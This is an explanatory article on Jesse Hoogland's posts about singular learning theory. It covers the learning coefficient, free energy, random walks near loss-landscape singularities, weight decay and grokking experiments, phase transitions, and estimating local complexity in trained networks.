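# Jesse Hoogland's explanatory posts on singular learning theory

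## What theory do the posts explain, and which posts are they?

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical account of how statistical models learn from data when many different settings of a model's parameters compute the same thing. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it in two textbooks, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*, nicknamed "the grey book" and "the green book" on LessWrong's reference page *Singular Learning Theory*. Neural networks are the case most people care about now. A network can have billions of parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights), and one can often shift many of them together without changing any output. Classical statistics assumes this does not happen.

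The grey book relies heavily on algebraic geometry. From early 2023, Jesse Hoogland wrote posts for readers who didn't know any. He published them on LessWrong, where much of the public discussion of AI safety takes place. He has a background in physics, according to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*, and the posts reflect it. He wrote the early ones under the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger in the winter 2022–23 cohort of SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for newcomers to alignment research. He later co-founded Timaeus, a non-profit that applies SLT to AI safety, and became its executive director. In 2026, according to the launch statement *Resolution fka Sequent*, he joined the founding team of Resolution, a larger non-profit that brings together researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team. The founders first called it Sequent but renamed it after finding a month-old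 startup with the same name. The new name refers partly, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, to the resolution of singularities, a technique central to SLT.

### The posts in order

The dates from April 2023 on are those on *Jesse Hoogland*, Hoogland's own LessWrong profile.

- Early 2023: *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, the first introduction. Singularities in the set of lowest-loss parameters determine how a model learns and how well it does on new data.
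- Early 2023, with Filip Sondej: a short post on the geometry of the loss landscape. Random motion along the bottom of the landscape lingers at singularities.
- Early 2023: a follow-up on regularization, the penalty that engineers add to the loss to keep weights small. The penalty may also help a network drift towards simpler solutions, though Hoogland's experiments failed to confirm it.
- 22 February 2023: *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (Hoogland, 2023). Classical learning theory starts from the wrong assumptions, and SLT is the likeliest replacement.
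- Between late February and mid-April 2023: *Empirical risk minimization is fundamentally confused*. Average error is a weak foundation for a theory of learning.
- 19 April 2023, a joint post: *Approximation is expensive, but the lunch is cheap*. Theorems about which functions a network can represent explain little about which ones it represents efficiently.
- 12 July 2023, with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden: *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Researchers should study a network's internal structure by following how it forms during training.
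- 11 October 2023, with van Wingerden: *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*. The right measure is the learning coefficient.
- 30 November 2023: *Generalization, from thermodynamics to statistical physics*. Worst-case bounds over a whole class of models cannot explain why trained networks generalize.
- 20 March 2024, a joint post: *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*. Small networks learn in distinct stages, which the learning coefficient helps to locate.

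The four critical posts, from February, spring, April and November 2023, form a sequence called *The Shallow Reality of ‘Deep Learning Theory’*. Hoogland had planned six posts, but the sequence lacks the one on optimization and the closing one, in which he meant to explain what makes SLT different.

### Loss, posterior and free energy

A model's loss landscape is a surface whose height at each setting of the parameters is the model's average error. The training loss is the error averaged over the samples at hand, and the population loss is the expected error over the distribution those samples come from.

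A simple example is a network with two weights, a and b, that outputs a·b·t for an input t. If the correct output is always zero, the network is exactly right whenever a = 0 or b = 0. The loss, here the average squared error, is proportional to a²b², so its lowest points form two lines that cross at the origin. The crossing is a singularity, a point where the set of lowest-loss points has no well-defined tangent. Cusps are singularities too.

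Watanabe's theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings and never commits to one. It starts with a prior φ(w) over parameters w. Let L(w) be the average, over n samples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each sample. The learner multiplies φ(w) by e^(−nL(w)) and rescales so that the total is one, which gives the posterior. The number the learner has to divide by in that rescaling is the probability of the data under the whole model class, and minus its logarithm is the free energy:

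F = −log ∫ φ(w) e^(−nL(w)) dw

A lower F is better. Because F comes from an integral over all of parameter space, it can be low either because the class contains parameters with small loss or because those parameters take up a lot of volume. Everything distinctive in SLT comes from the second reason.

Classical statistics has a formula for F. Assume that the loss has one lowest point and curves upward from it in every direction. With plenty of data the integrand is then close to a bell curve whose width in each direction is proportional to 1/√n. With d parameters the integral shrinks like n^(−d/2), and so

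F ≈ nL + (d/2) log n

where L is now the loss at the lowest point. Statisticians know this as the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. The first term rewards fit. The second charges a price of ½ log n for each parameter, needed or not.

If the loss is flat in one direction, the bell curve has no defined width there, because nothing holds that parameter in place. The formula above leaves out half the logarithm of the determinant of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). That term is a harmless constant in the classical case, but it goes to minus infinity when one curvature is zero. A popular fix is to add a small number to the Hessian so that the determinant is no longer zero. In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland jokingly calls this "a dirty, insidious practice". The criticism is justified, because a step in a flat direction changes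 nothing the model does, so penalizing the model for that direction overstates its number of effective parameters.

Watanabe's formula counts them differently:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

Here λ is the learning coefficient, which the posts also call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), and m is its multiplicity. Hoogland introduces λ as a measure of how "bad" a singularity is. There is a more concrete definition by volume. Take all parameters whose population loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume V they fill shrinks too, at a rate that defines both numbers:

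V(ε) ≈ constant × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that near-optimal parameters stay plentiful even under a strict standard. With n samples, the factor e^(−nL) suppresses any parameter whose excess loss is much above 1/n, so the integral is roughly e^(−nL) times V(1/n). Put ε = 1/n into the volume law, take minus the logarithm, and Watanabe's formula comes out. (The full proof also has to control the random difference between training loss and population loss, and that is where most of the difficulty lies.)

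### Four cases with two parameters

With two parameters, V is an area, and one can find λ and m with school calculus. The table uses the square where x and y are both between −1 and 1.

| Excess loss | Lowest-loss set | Area with excess loss below ε | λ | m | Area at ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | a point | πε | 1 | 1 | 0.000003 |
| y² | a line | 4√ε | 1/2 | 1 | 0.004 |
| x²y² | two crossing lines | 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε) | 1/2 | 2 | 0.032 |
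| (y² − x³)² | a curve with a cusp | about 8ε^(5/12) − 4√ε | 5/12 | 1 | 0.021 |

For x² + y² the region is a disc of radius √ε. Both parameters matter, λ equals d/2, and Watanabe's formula reduces to the BIC.

For y², the region where the loss is below ε is a strip of half-width √ε. The parameter x has no effect on the loss, so λ is 1/2 rather than d/2 = 1. The minima form a straight line, which has a tangent everywhere and therefore no singularity. Flat directions alone can bring λ below d/2, so the slogan that singularities explain the whole reduction is incomplete.

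The toy network has loss x²y². Near the horizontal line, the region where the loss is at most ε has half-width √ε/|x|, so it widens towards the crossing. Adding up these widths, which are proportional to 1/|x|, gives a logarithm. This is the extra factor that corresponds to m = 2, while the exponent stays at 1/2.

The area near the cusp can be found by rescaling. With δ = √ε, the condition becomes |y² − x³| < δ. Substituting x = δ^(1/3)u and y = δ^(1/2)v turns this into |v² − u³| < 1, a region of finite area (about 8). The area in the original coordinates is this area times δ^(1/3) × δ^(1/2) = δ^(5/6), which is ε^(5/12). Away from the cusp the curve is smooth, and the area of its neighbourhood shrinks like ε^(1/2), which is faster. So as ε approaches zero, the cusp accounts for nearly all of the near-optimal area.

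These tricks stop working in higher dimensions, where Watanabe uses resolution of singularities. This method changes to coordinates in which the excess loss is locally a product of powers. Each coordinate u contributes a factor u^(2k) to the loss, and the change of variables contributes a factor u^h to the volume. Each coordinate therefore gives a candidate value (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the largest number of coordinates that attain it at the same point. For the cusp, the coordinate with the smallest value has h = 4 and 2k = 12, which again gives 5/12.

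The last column of the table shows that a smaller λ doesn't guarantee a larger area at a given ε. The cusp has the smaller λ, so its area must eventually exceed the crossing's as ε shrinks, but at ε = 10⁻⁶ it is still smaller. The two areas become equal only near ε = 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to roughly ten billion samples, even with only two parameters.

### The claim of the first introduction, and its doubts

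Parameter space usually contains many kinds of lowest-loss point, each with its own λ and m. As n grows, the points with the smallest λ dominate the integral, and among points with equal λ, those with the largest m dominate. This leads to the central claim of *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, that the most degenerate singularities govern the behaviour of the whole model. Hoogland calls singularities with a small λ "complex", which can confuse readers because he pairs them with simple functions. The model has few effective parameters at such a singularity (2λ, for comparison with d), and by Occam's razor he expects the functions it computes there to generalize better.

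But the link to generalization goes beyond Occam's razor. The expected loss on the next sample is the average increase in F when n grows by one. If F is approximated by nL + λ log n, that increase is about L + λ/n, whereas the classical formula would give L + d/(2n). A network with a million parameters and a λ of 10,000 would therefore have the same excess error as a classical model with 20,000 parameters.

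Hoogland singles out neural networks because they have an unusual number of symmetries, meaning changes to the weights that leave the computation the same. Some come with the architecture. For example, one can swap two hidden neurons along with their connections or, with the common ReLU activation, double the weights into a neuron and halve the weights out of it. Because these symmetries are always present, they do little to distinguish one solution from another. He is more interested in symmetries that hold only at particular weights. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value. Other such symmetries arise when several non-zero weights cancel. A network can gain or lose these symmetries as it learns, which changes its number of effective parameters. He connects these changes to phase transitions, in which the posterior shifts from one region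 of parameter space to another as data accumulate.

A commenter asked whether anyone had shown the "because" in the title. Hoogland replied, in a comment collected on the page *Jesse Hoogland*, that the proof takes a few dozen pages of Watanabe's 2009 book. He told another commenter that the claim is exact for Bayesian inference but "still conjectural for real NNs".

The post ends with a list of objections, several of which Hoogland dismisses. Engineers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, but he expected the results to carry over to higher levels of the landscape. ReLU networks break the theorems' assumption that the loss is a smooth function with a power series, which he thought unimportant. To the objection that the formulas hold only as n goes to infinity, he answered that a few trillion tokens of training text is "a heck of a lot closer to infinity than it is to zero".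 That last reply is too quick, because what counts as large depends on the model, as the cusp shows. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* makes the same point about networks, which have so many dimensions that the formula's error at finite data can be exponentially large in something like the number of parameters. Hoogland also conceded that small but non-zero curvatures are a useful guide to how well a particular network generalizes, which partly retracts the mockery of Hessians.

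Hoogland accepted three objections. One is that the "generalization error" in the formulas is, in his phrase, "a contrived kind of theoretical device". It averages over the posterior and over possible data sets, whereas an engineer measures one trained network on held-out data. He hoped that researchers could get from the first quantity to the second. Another is that the post assumes throughout that some setting of the parameters matches the true distribution exactly, which is not the case in real systems. Hoogland thought that extending the theory to such cases was manageable for models that Watanabe calls renormalizable, and unexplored for the rest.

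The doubt Hoogland ranked highest was whether the theory applies to the way networks are actually trained. Engineers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than Bayesian updating. SGD adjusts a single setting of the weights to reduce the loss on one small random batch of data after another, and Hoogland said he was not sold on the idea that networks trained this way are doing Bayesian inference. He guessed that the theory might extend to any process that lowers free energy. The question was still open almost two years later, when he described much of the work at Timaeus as finding out how far the Bayesian predictions transfer to SGD, in the podcast interview Filan (2024), *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*. His post with Sondej was his first, informal attempt to connect the Bayesian theory to SGD.

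## Why would a few singular points affect the whole of learning?

Hoogland had already published his first introduction when he wrote the post with Sondej, but he still found its central claim counterintuitive. Training will almost never land exactly on a singularity, so it isn't obvious why singularities should matter to a network that ends up somewhere else. He and Sondej suggest that late in training the weights wander randomly along the bottom of the loss landscape and get trapped by singularities. If the functions near singularities are also simpler, this random movement would tend to lead to solutions that generalize.

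### A walker on crossing lines

Hoogland and Sondej first assume that training has gone on so long that the network never leaves the set of lowest-loss points. They model the network as a walker on a curve that crosses itself. Every step is the same length, and the walker is equally likely to land on any point of the curve at that distance. In their drawing, a walker close to a crossing has seven such points. Six of them lie towards the crossing or beyond it, so the odds of moving that way are 6:1.

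Next they replace the curve with a discrete version, in which several rings of nodes share a single node and the walker hops at random between neighbours. In the long run, the share of time the walker spends at each node is proportional to that node's number of neighbours, a standard result in graph theory. With two rings, the shared node has four neighbours and the others have two, so the walker spends twice as much time there as at any other node. With three rings, it spends three times as much. They then let the rings grow without limit, which is supposed to recover the continuous case.

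It does, but the effect disappears as the steps shrink. Suppose k rings of N nodes meet at one node. The neighbour counts add up to 2kN over the whole graph, and the shared node accounts for 2k of that, so the walker spends 1/N of its time there. With rings of 100 nodes this is 1%, whether two rings meet or twenty. But the walker would also spend 1% of its time at each node of a single 100-node ring. Adding rings only divides the rest of its time among more nodes. As N grows, the 1/N share goes to zero. The 6:1 odds have the same weakness, because they hold only within about one step of the crossing, and the steps are shrinking.

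### Brownian motion in a valley

A real network can leave the lowest-loss set a little, so the second model allows this. The walker now performs Brownian motion (continuous random jiggling) while the slope of a landscape pulls it downhill. With the crossing placed at the origin, the landscape is

U(x, y) = a · min(x², y²)

This gives two straight valleys that cross, and the parameter *a* sets how steep their sides are. Opposite edges join up, so a walker that leaves on the right comes back on the left.

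Textbook physics predicts that the long-run probability density follows the Gibbs distribution, which is proportional to e^(−U) at each point. Hoogland and Sondej simulated the motion and found much more probability around the origin than the Gibbs distribution predicts, even at points off the valley floor.

This can't be right for continuous motion. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the same kind of motion, a downhill push of −∇U plus random noise of constant strength, and its stationary density is proportional to e^(−U). The discrepancy must therefore come from the simulation, which moves the walker in finite steps. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, collect results on how such steps go wrong near degenerate points. On some landscapes the simulated walker never settles into the right distribution, and it can diverge where the slope grows faster than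 linearly.

The slope of min(x², y²) grows only linearly, so divergence is not the problem. The steps may have been too long, or the run too short (a walker drifting along a valley needs a hundred times as long to cover ten times the distance). The kinks in the landscape are another possible cause. Along the diagonals, where x² = y², the downhill direction switches abruptly from one valley to the other, and a step that crosses a diagonal follows the wrong slope for part of its length. The diagonals meet at the origin, where the surplus appeared. No test was run to separate these causes.

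Singularities in Watanabe's theory need no advantage beyond what the Gibbs distribution already gives them, because the posterior is itself a Gibbs distribution, with nL in place of U and the prior as an extra factor. In the discussion under *My impression of singular learning theory*, the post's author asked what SLT could add if the factor e^(−U) already accounts for the geometry. The reply was that SLT makes the integral easier to evaluate, because with enough data only a narrow band around the lowest-loss set matters.

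In a footnote, Hoogland and Sondej call their argument hand-waving and ask readers not to take it too seriously as a model of SGD. They say the proper account uses the density of states, which is how much of parameter space lies at each level of loss.

On that account, the crossing in the post's own landscape is not special, because each valley keeps the same width all the way along. With a = 1, the area where U is below ε in the square from −1 to 1 is 8√ε − 4ε, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1, as for a single line. For the loss x²y² of the small network that outputs a·b·t, the valleys widen towards the crossing, which raises m to 2. If the density is proportional to e^(−nx²y²) with n at one million, about 42% of the probability lies in the small central square where x and y are both between −0.1 and 0.1. With min(x², y²) in the exponent instead, that square gets 10%, which is its share of the valleys'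 length. At n = 10¹² the 42% becomes 69%, so the probability does concentrate near the crossing as n grows, but slowly.

A version of the trap does work on x²y². Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies a walker that starts on the valley floor, where the downhill pull is so strong that it can hardly leave. The walker jiggles quickly across the valley and slowly along it. The jiggling across keeps the average loss the same everywhere along the floor. Because the valley is narrower further from the crossing, this jiggling also pushes the walker along the floor towards the crossing, with a strength of one over the distance to it. The walker reaches the crossing and stays there. The trap therefore comes from the widening of the valley, not from the number of ways out of the crossing. On min(x², y²) the slope points straight across the valley,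 and there is no such push.

Larsson also considers unequal valleys that cross. For a loss of x⁴y², the line x = 0 has λ = 1/4 and the line y = 0 has λ = 1/2. A walker that starts on the second line drifts to the first and never leaves it. More generally, Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion, which passes only from less singular to more singular parts of the lowest-loss set. This result requires a loss that can be written as a power series and noise of equal strength in every direction. Larsson has not yet proved that the walker's motion converges to this limit.

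### Training loss or population loss?

If the walker does get trapped at a singularity, it is not obvious what it gains. Watanabe's λ is a property of the population loss, and in the realizable case, where some setting of the parameters matches the truth exactly, every point in the lowest-loss set computes the same function. Moving along the two lowest-loss lines of the network that outputs a·b·t therefore can't improve its function.

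As Levine states the result, a small λ lowers the error of a prediction averaged over the posterior. Around a very singular point, more of the neighbouring parameters compute nearly the right function, so averaging over them adds less error. Hoogland made a similar point in a comment, saying that singular points need not generalize well themselves but have a disproportionate effect on how models in that landscape generalize.

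The posts, however, describe drifting along the set of lowest training loss. The functions on that set differ away from the training data, so drifting along it could help. But the training loss has its own λ, and a low value can simply mean that there is little data.

A commenter on *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* raised this problem by asking about curves through three data points. Exactly one quadratic fits. A quartic has more coefficients than three points can determine, so a family of quartics fits, and the training loss is flat along that family. By the post's way of counting, the quadratic and the quartic both seem to have three effective parameters, and so does a polynomial of degree 19, which nobody expects to do well on new data. Hoogland replied that the quartic has four degrees of freedom and the degree-19 polynomial has 19 (five and 20 with the constant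 term), and that only relations among the coefficients, such as a = b, would lower these numbers.

That is the right answer for the population loss. Only one set of coefficients reproduces the true curve over a range of inputs, so λ is half the number of coefficients, which is 3/2 for the quadratic, 5/2 for the quartic and 10 for the degree-19 polynomial. For the training loss on three points, λ is 3/2 for all these polynomials, because three points impose three conditions however many coefficients there are.

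The commenter then distinguished two types of flatness. "Type A" comes from limited data, and the functions along it agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. "Type B" is built into the model, as in (a + b)x² + cx + d, where only the sum of a and b affects the function. The commenter suspected that large networks have far more of type A. Hoogland answered that a learner has access only to the training loss. Hoogland later added that the distinction matters little in practice because both types lower the effective dimension and can trap random motion, but the polynomials suggest that it matters a good deal.

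Neither of them noticed that another of the commenter's examples lacks what the post's mechanism needs, which is a singularity and a choice of functions at the same time. The model is f(x) = a + bx + cdx², and the data are two points at height zero, at x = 0 and x = 1. The commenter thought that the lowest-loss set had a singularity where all four parameters are zero. But a perfect fit requires a = 0 and b = −cd, which describes a smooth surface. The functions on it differ, but it has no singularity. With a third point at height zero, the conditions become a = 0, b = 0 and cd = 0. These describe two lines that cross at a singularity, but every point on them gives the zero function.

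Larger models can offer both. Even then, being trapped near the singularity helps only if the functions there are better, as another commenter objected under the post Hoogland wrote with Sondej. Hoogland agreed that the conclusion had originally been worded too strongly.

### Weight decay and the attempts at grokking

In the follow-up post, Hoogland wrote that SGD is pretty much stuck once it reaches the floor of a flat valley. Engineers usually add weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. He wondered whether it also serves a hidden function by tilting the valley floor, which keeps the network moving until it reaches a better solution by chance.

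His toy model is the same pair of valleys with a penalty of adjustable strength, centred on (−1, −1) so that it doesn't directly favour the crossing. He started many runs at random points, took 100 steps of gradient descent with noise added to each, and recorded where the runs ended. With little noise and no penalty, they tended to end away from the crossing, and Hoogland called the singularity "repulsive". With more noise or a modest penalty, they tended to end near it, even though the penalty meant it no longer had the lowest total loss. Adding momentum made little difference.

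However, nothing in this model pushes runs away from the crossing. They appear to be repelled only because few of them start near it. Each run follows the slope straight across to the nearer valley, so a run that starts at (0.3, 0.8) ends near (0, 0.8). To end within 0.1 of the crossing, a run has to start in the central square. If the starting points are spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1, only 1% of them are in that central square, although 10% of the valleys' length lies within 0.1 of the crossing.

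The set-up may also explain part of the later attraction. The edges no longer join up in this experiment, so strong noise spreads the runs outwards from the middle, where the crossing is. The penalty also pulls runs from the two positive arms past the crossing, and some could be passing it when the runs are counted after 100 steps. Repeating the experiment with a single valley would show how much the crossing itself contributes.

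Hoogland then tried the idea on real networks. Grokking happens when a network suddenly generalizes long after memorizing its training data. The usual test case is modular addition (sums that wrap around, as on a clock), where grokking normally requires weight decay. If weight decay works only by keeping the network's weights moving, other ways of moving them should also produce grokking.

He tried rewarding the network for moving away from its starting point, penalizing its distance from a larger weight norm (the overall size of the weights), and adding extra noise after each step. The best lasting gain in test accuracy was about 5% over Adam, a popular variant of SGD, run without weight decay. Pushing the network towards large weights raised accuracy by up to 40%, but the gain was unstable and the network finished worse than it had started. These methods worked only with little or no momentum,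 and worked best when the network started near 50% test accuracy.

He also tried Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that simulates a particle rolling over the landscape. This is the cleanest way to explore the lowest-loss set, but it failed with every setting he tried. It also failed with weight decay switched on, where at low temperature it should have behaved like slow gradient descent, so this null result is weak evidence. Hoogland thought his code was right and blamed the high dimension and his limited computing budget.

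One commenter pointed out that grokking also happens with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and through the slingshot mechanism, in which bursts of instability under optimizers like Adam set off grokking without any explicit penalty. The commenter could reproduce the slingshot mechanism consistently only in transformers with two or more layers. The commenter also cited experiments that directly link grokking to the weight norm. Hoogland accepted that the norm is important, because those experiments covered images, film reviews and molecules as well as arithmetic. He doubted that it fully explained grokking and wanted to see a task on which the generalizing solution has large weights.

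Hoogland concluded that the strong form of the hypothesis, that weight decay works by making the landscape navigable, is probably wrong. Small weights help in their own right. He kept a weaker form because of the short-lived gains with large weights. In this form, exploring the lowest-loss set may still favour simpler solutions.

Later theory supports the first part. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove that training with a very small weight decay has two phases, and they attribute grokking to the second. The weights first settle on a set of flat points, as they would without weight decay, and then drift slowly along it in the direction that reduces their norm. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives an example with three weights and one training sample, whose inputs are all 1 and whose target is 3. The weights first reach the plane w₁ + w₂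 + w₃ = 3, then move straight to its point of smallest norm, (1, 1, 1), which is the rule for adding three numbers. The drift needs no noise, and in this example it happens on a plane, which has no singularities.

A commenter on the first introduction used weight decay to raise a more basic objection. The commenter had found flat directions at the minimum of a small network, but they vanished when weight decay was added. Engineers use weight decay almost everywhere and it improves generalization, so the commenter asked whether this falsified the theory. Hoogland agreed that weight decay tends to break the symmetries, but he thought it too gentle to change the important geometry. He added that flat directions survive weight decay if they depend on the true function rather than the architecture.

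The last claim fails for the network that outputs a·b·t. Its flat lines exist only because the true output is zero, and the penalty still leaves the origin as the only minimum. Whether the objection succeeds depends on how the penalty scales. A penalty that stays fixed while nL grows acts as a prior and doesn't change λ. Larsson finds an equivalent result for the random walker, where a fixed penalty only adds a drift towards smaller weights. A penalty that is a fixed part of the average loss grows with the amount of data and does remove the flat lines. In this example the origin is both the point where the flat lines cross and the point of smallest norm, so finding the network there wouldn't show which of those properties was the reason.

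### Is SGD drawn to degenerate regions?

Weight decay aside, the mechanism needs noise that moves the network along the valley floor, and batch noise may not do this. If a network fits every training sample exactly and the loss is squared error, the gradient is zero on every sample, and therefore on every batch, so SGD stops, whereas the noise in Larsson's model never does. The theorem also doesn't cover the case that Larsson singles out as especially interesting, in which the noise follows the curvature of the loss. Other models of SGD noise have the opposite limitation. According to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), the standard framework assumes quadratic minima and so misses what happens at degenerate ones.

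Researchers can at least measure degeneracy in trained networks. They estimate a local λ by deliberately adding noise to the training steps and recording how far the loss rises. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers that do this on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters, where the true values are known. They found that the samplers recover real local information, although no existing theorem explains why. In the follow-up post, Hoogland had suggested that a sampler's tendency to get stuck in corners might be an advantage in deep learning, but the paper with Hitchcock treats departures from the true local geometry as errors. Even an accurate estimate describes only the surroundings of the point that SGD reached and doesn't explain why SGD reached it.

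The evidence from training runs is correlational. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, by Hoogland and colleagues, tracks the local λ of a small language model and of a transformer trained on regression problems. Changes in degeneracy coincided with changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour, which the paper calls "suggestive evidence" of a link. A stronger test would be to predict which of several equally good regions SGD will end up in. One of the central open questions Levine lists is whether gradient descent selects solutions the way Bayesian learning does.

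## How do the posts explain sudden changes during learning?

During training, a network's loss can stay level for a long time and then drop sharply, sometimes just as the network gains a new ability. The posts explain these drops by internal model selection. Statisticians use free energy to choose between models, and internal model selection uses it in the same way to choose between regions of a single model's parameter space. By Watanabe's formula, the free energy F of a region is roughly nL + λ log n, where L is now the lowest loss in that region and λ is its learning coefficient. The region's posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest F contains nearly all the probability.

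Suppose region A has an excess loss of 0.05 and λ = 2, while region B has no excess loss and λ = 10. Then A's free energy is 0.05n + 2 log n and B's is 10 log n. B's free energy drops below A's at about 1,120 samples, where 0.05n = 8 log n.

| Samples | F of A | F of B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.2 | 46.1 | tens of trillions to one for A |
| 1,000 | 63.8 | 69.1 | about 190 to 1 for A |
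| 1,120 | 70.0 | 70.2 | about even |
| 1,250 | 76.8 | 71.3 | about 230 to 1 for B |

A leads at first because good parameters are more plentiful there. But every new sample adds 0.05 to A's free energy, while the penalty for B's extra complexity grows only with log n. The switch is abrupt. As n grows by a quarter, the odds go from 190 to 1 in favor of A to 230 to 1 in favor of B. In a classical model, the posterior just narrows around one point, without any such switch.

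*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* (2023) compares the process to a receding sea. The water level is the loss that the data still allow, and the flooded area is the set of acceptable parameters. A simple but inaccurate solution is a broad, shallow puddle. According to the post, such puddles "vanish all at once" because they are so degenerate, but this is true only if λ is below 1. A puddle's area is proportional to its depth to the power λ, so when 90% of the depth has drained, a puddle with λ = 1/4 still has 56% of its area. One with λ = 2 has 1% left, so it has faded gradually. For region A, the change is abrupt because the difference in loss is multiplied by n.

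### Simpler singularities, more complex functions

A caption in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* reads, "the relevant singularity becomes progressively simpler with more data". This means that the model gets more complex, though a lay reader could easily conclude the opposite. Hoogland calls a singularity complex when its λ is small, so a "simpler" singularity has a larger λ and more effective parameters, as B has compared with A. The post also describes a network finding more complex singularities, which seems to contradict the caption. Both statements are correct, because learning favors the region with the smaller λ when regions fit equally well, but eventually favors a better-fitting region even if its λ is larger.

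The caption's picture comes from figure 7.6 in Watanabe's 2009 book. Hoogland told a commenter that the claim behind the figure is "more conjectural than much of the rest of the book". One reason for caution is that the free energy formula is a theorem about the limit as n goes to infinity, where the region with the lowest loss already has the lowest free energy. Every transition happens at smaller n, where the terms the formula omits can matter. If those terms favoured A by 5, it would take over 100 more samples for B's free energy to fall below A's.

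### From samples to training steps

A Bayesian phase transition happens as the number of samples n grows, whereas a network trained with SGD changes from one training step to the next, often on a fixed dataset. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) nonetheless conjecture that most of what researchers call phase transitions in training are phase transitions in Watanabe's sense. They admit that this connection is not obvious, because a training run is like a single particle, and physics has no phase transitions of a single particle.

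The posts justify linking transitions in the posterior to transitions in SGD on the grounds that both are caused by the geometry of the loss landscape. This is a reason to expect the same stopping places, but not the same moves between them, because the posterior can shift to a distant region without passing through the points in between, whereas SGD has to follow a path there.

A rival explanation for stages in training doesn't involve a posterior. In deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later, so the loss falls in steps as complexity rises. When a reader asked whether the bias towards simple solutions is a property of neural networks or of Bayesian learning, Hoogland answered in *All of Jesse Hoogland's Comments + Replies* that it is a property of singular models under Bayesian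 learning. For SGD, he pointed to experiments in which the estimated λ climbs from about zero during training. But both explanations predict that climb, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed the post favourably, wrote that SLT lacks both a link between Bayesian inference and SGD and an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models. Because exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, Kosoy suggested extending the theory to an algorithm that computers can run. Kosoy also doubted that phase transitions should be the central object of study, since SLT might explain generalization with or without them.

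### Estimating λ near a trained network

To test the conjecture, researchers need the λ of the place where a network currently is. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* explains a method by Edmund Lau, Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei. Start from the trained weights w*, sample many nearby settings w, and record how much higher their loss is on average:

λ̂ = (average of nL(w) − nL(w*)) / log n

Here L is the training loss. The sampler, a noisy version of SGD, draws w with probability proportional to

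exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²), with β = 1/log n

The factor β flattens the distribution so that the samples spread out, and γ sets the strength of a pull back towards w*.

The formula follows from the volume law, which makes the average excess loss under the weighting e^(−nβε) equal to λ/(nβ). Since β = 1/log n, multiplying this by n and dividing by log n gives λ. With λ = 10 and a million samples, the average excess loss is only about 0.00014.

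The post argues that the Hessian cannot measure complexity. The losses x⁴ + y⁴ and x²y⁴ both have a Hessian of zero at the origin, but the first has λ = 1/2 and the second λ = 1/4. The post originally said that the Hessian's rank gives an upper bound on complexity, but a later edit corrected this to a lower bound.

The post acknowledges that the estimator has serious weaknesses. The estimate depends on γ, the step size and the number of samples, although the true λ doesn't. It can be far too high, infinite or even negative. A negative estimate means that the sampler has moved to weights with a much lower loss than w*, which easily happens if w* isn't a minimum. The post's main requirement is therefore that the estimates rank networks in the right order, even if the values are inaccurate. When a reader asked about saddle points, where the loss still falls in some directions, the reply was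 that the estimates seem sensible there but that theory doesn't yet account for this.

### Polygons in a toy model

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence for internal model selection. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. The paper studies a network that is trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and then reconstruct the six. Only one input is non-zero at a time. Each input has two weights, which define an arrow in the plane, and in the best solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon represents all six inputs, while a pentagon leaves one out.

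In this model, λ is half the number of parameter directions that affect the loss. There are 18 parameters, made up of 12 weights and six biases. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions at the hexagon, so λ = 8.5. At the pentagon, the unused arrow and its bias can also vary freely, which removes three more directions and gives λ = 7. The hexagon has the lower loss, at 0.04819 compared with 0.06874 for the pentagon.

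The hexagon should overtake at about 445 samples, based on loss and λ alone. Chen and colleagues also included the constant terms, which moved the prediction to about 600. They then sampled the posterior for ten data sets at each sample size and found that the switch happened between 600 and 700 samples. So internal model selection can work at realistic sample sizes, at least in a model with 18 parameters and known constants.

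Chen and colleagues also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 samples, starting near a square. The loss levelled off near known polygons and dropped between them, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. Another 400 runs, started from posterior samples, had the same plateaus. But they never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, the one transition they had confirmed for the Bayesian learner.

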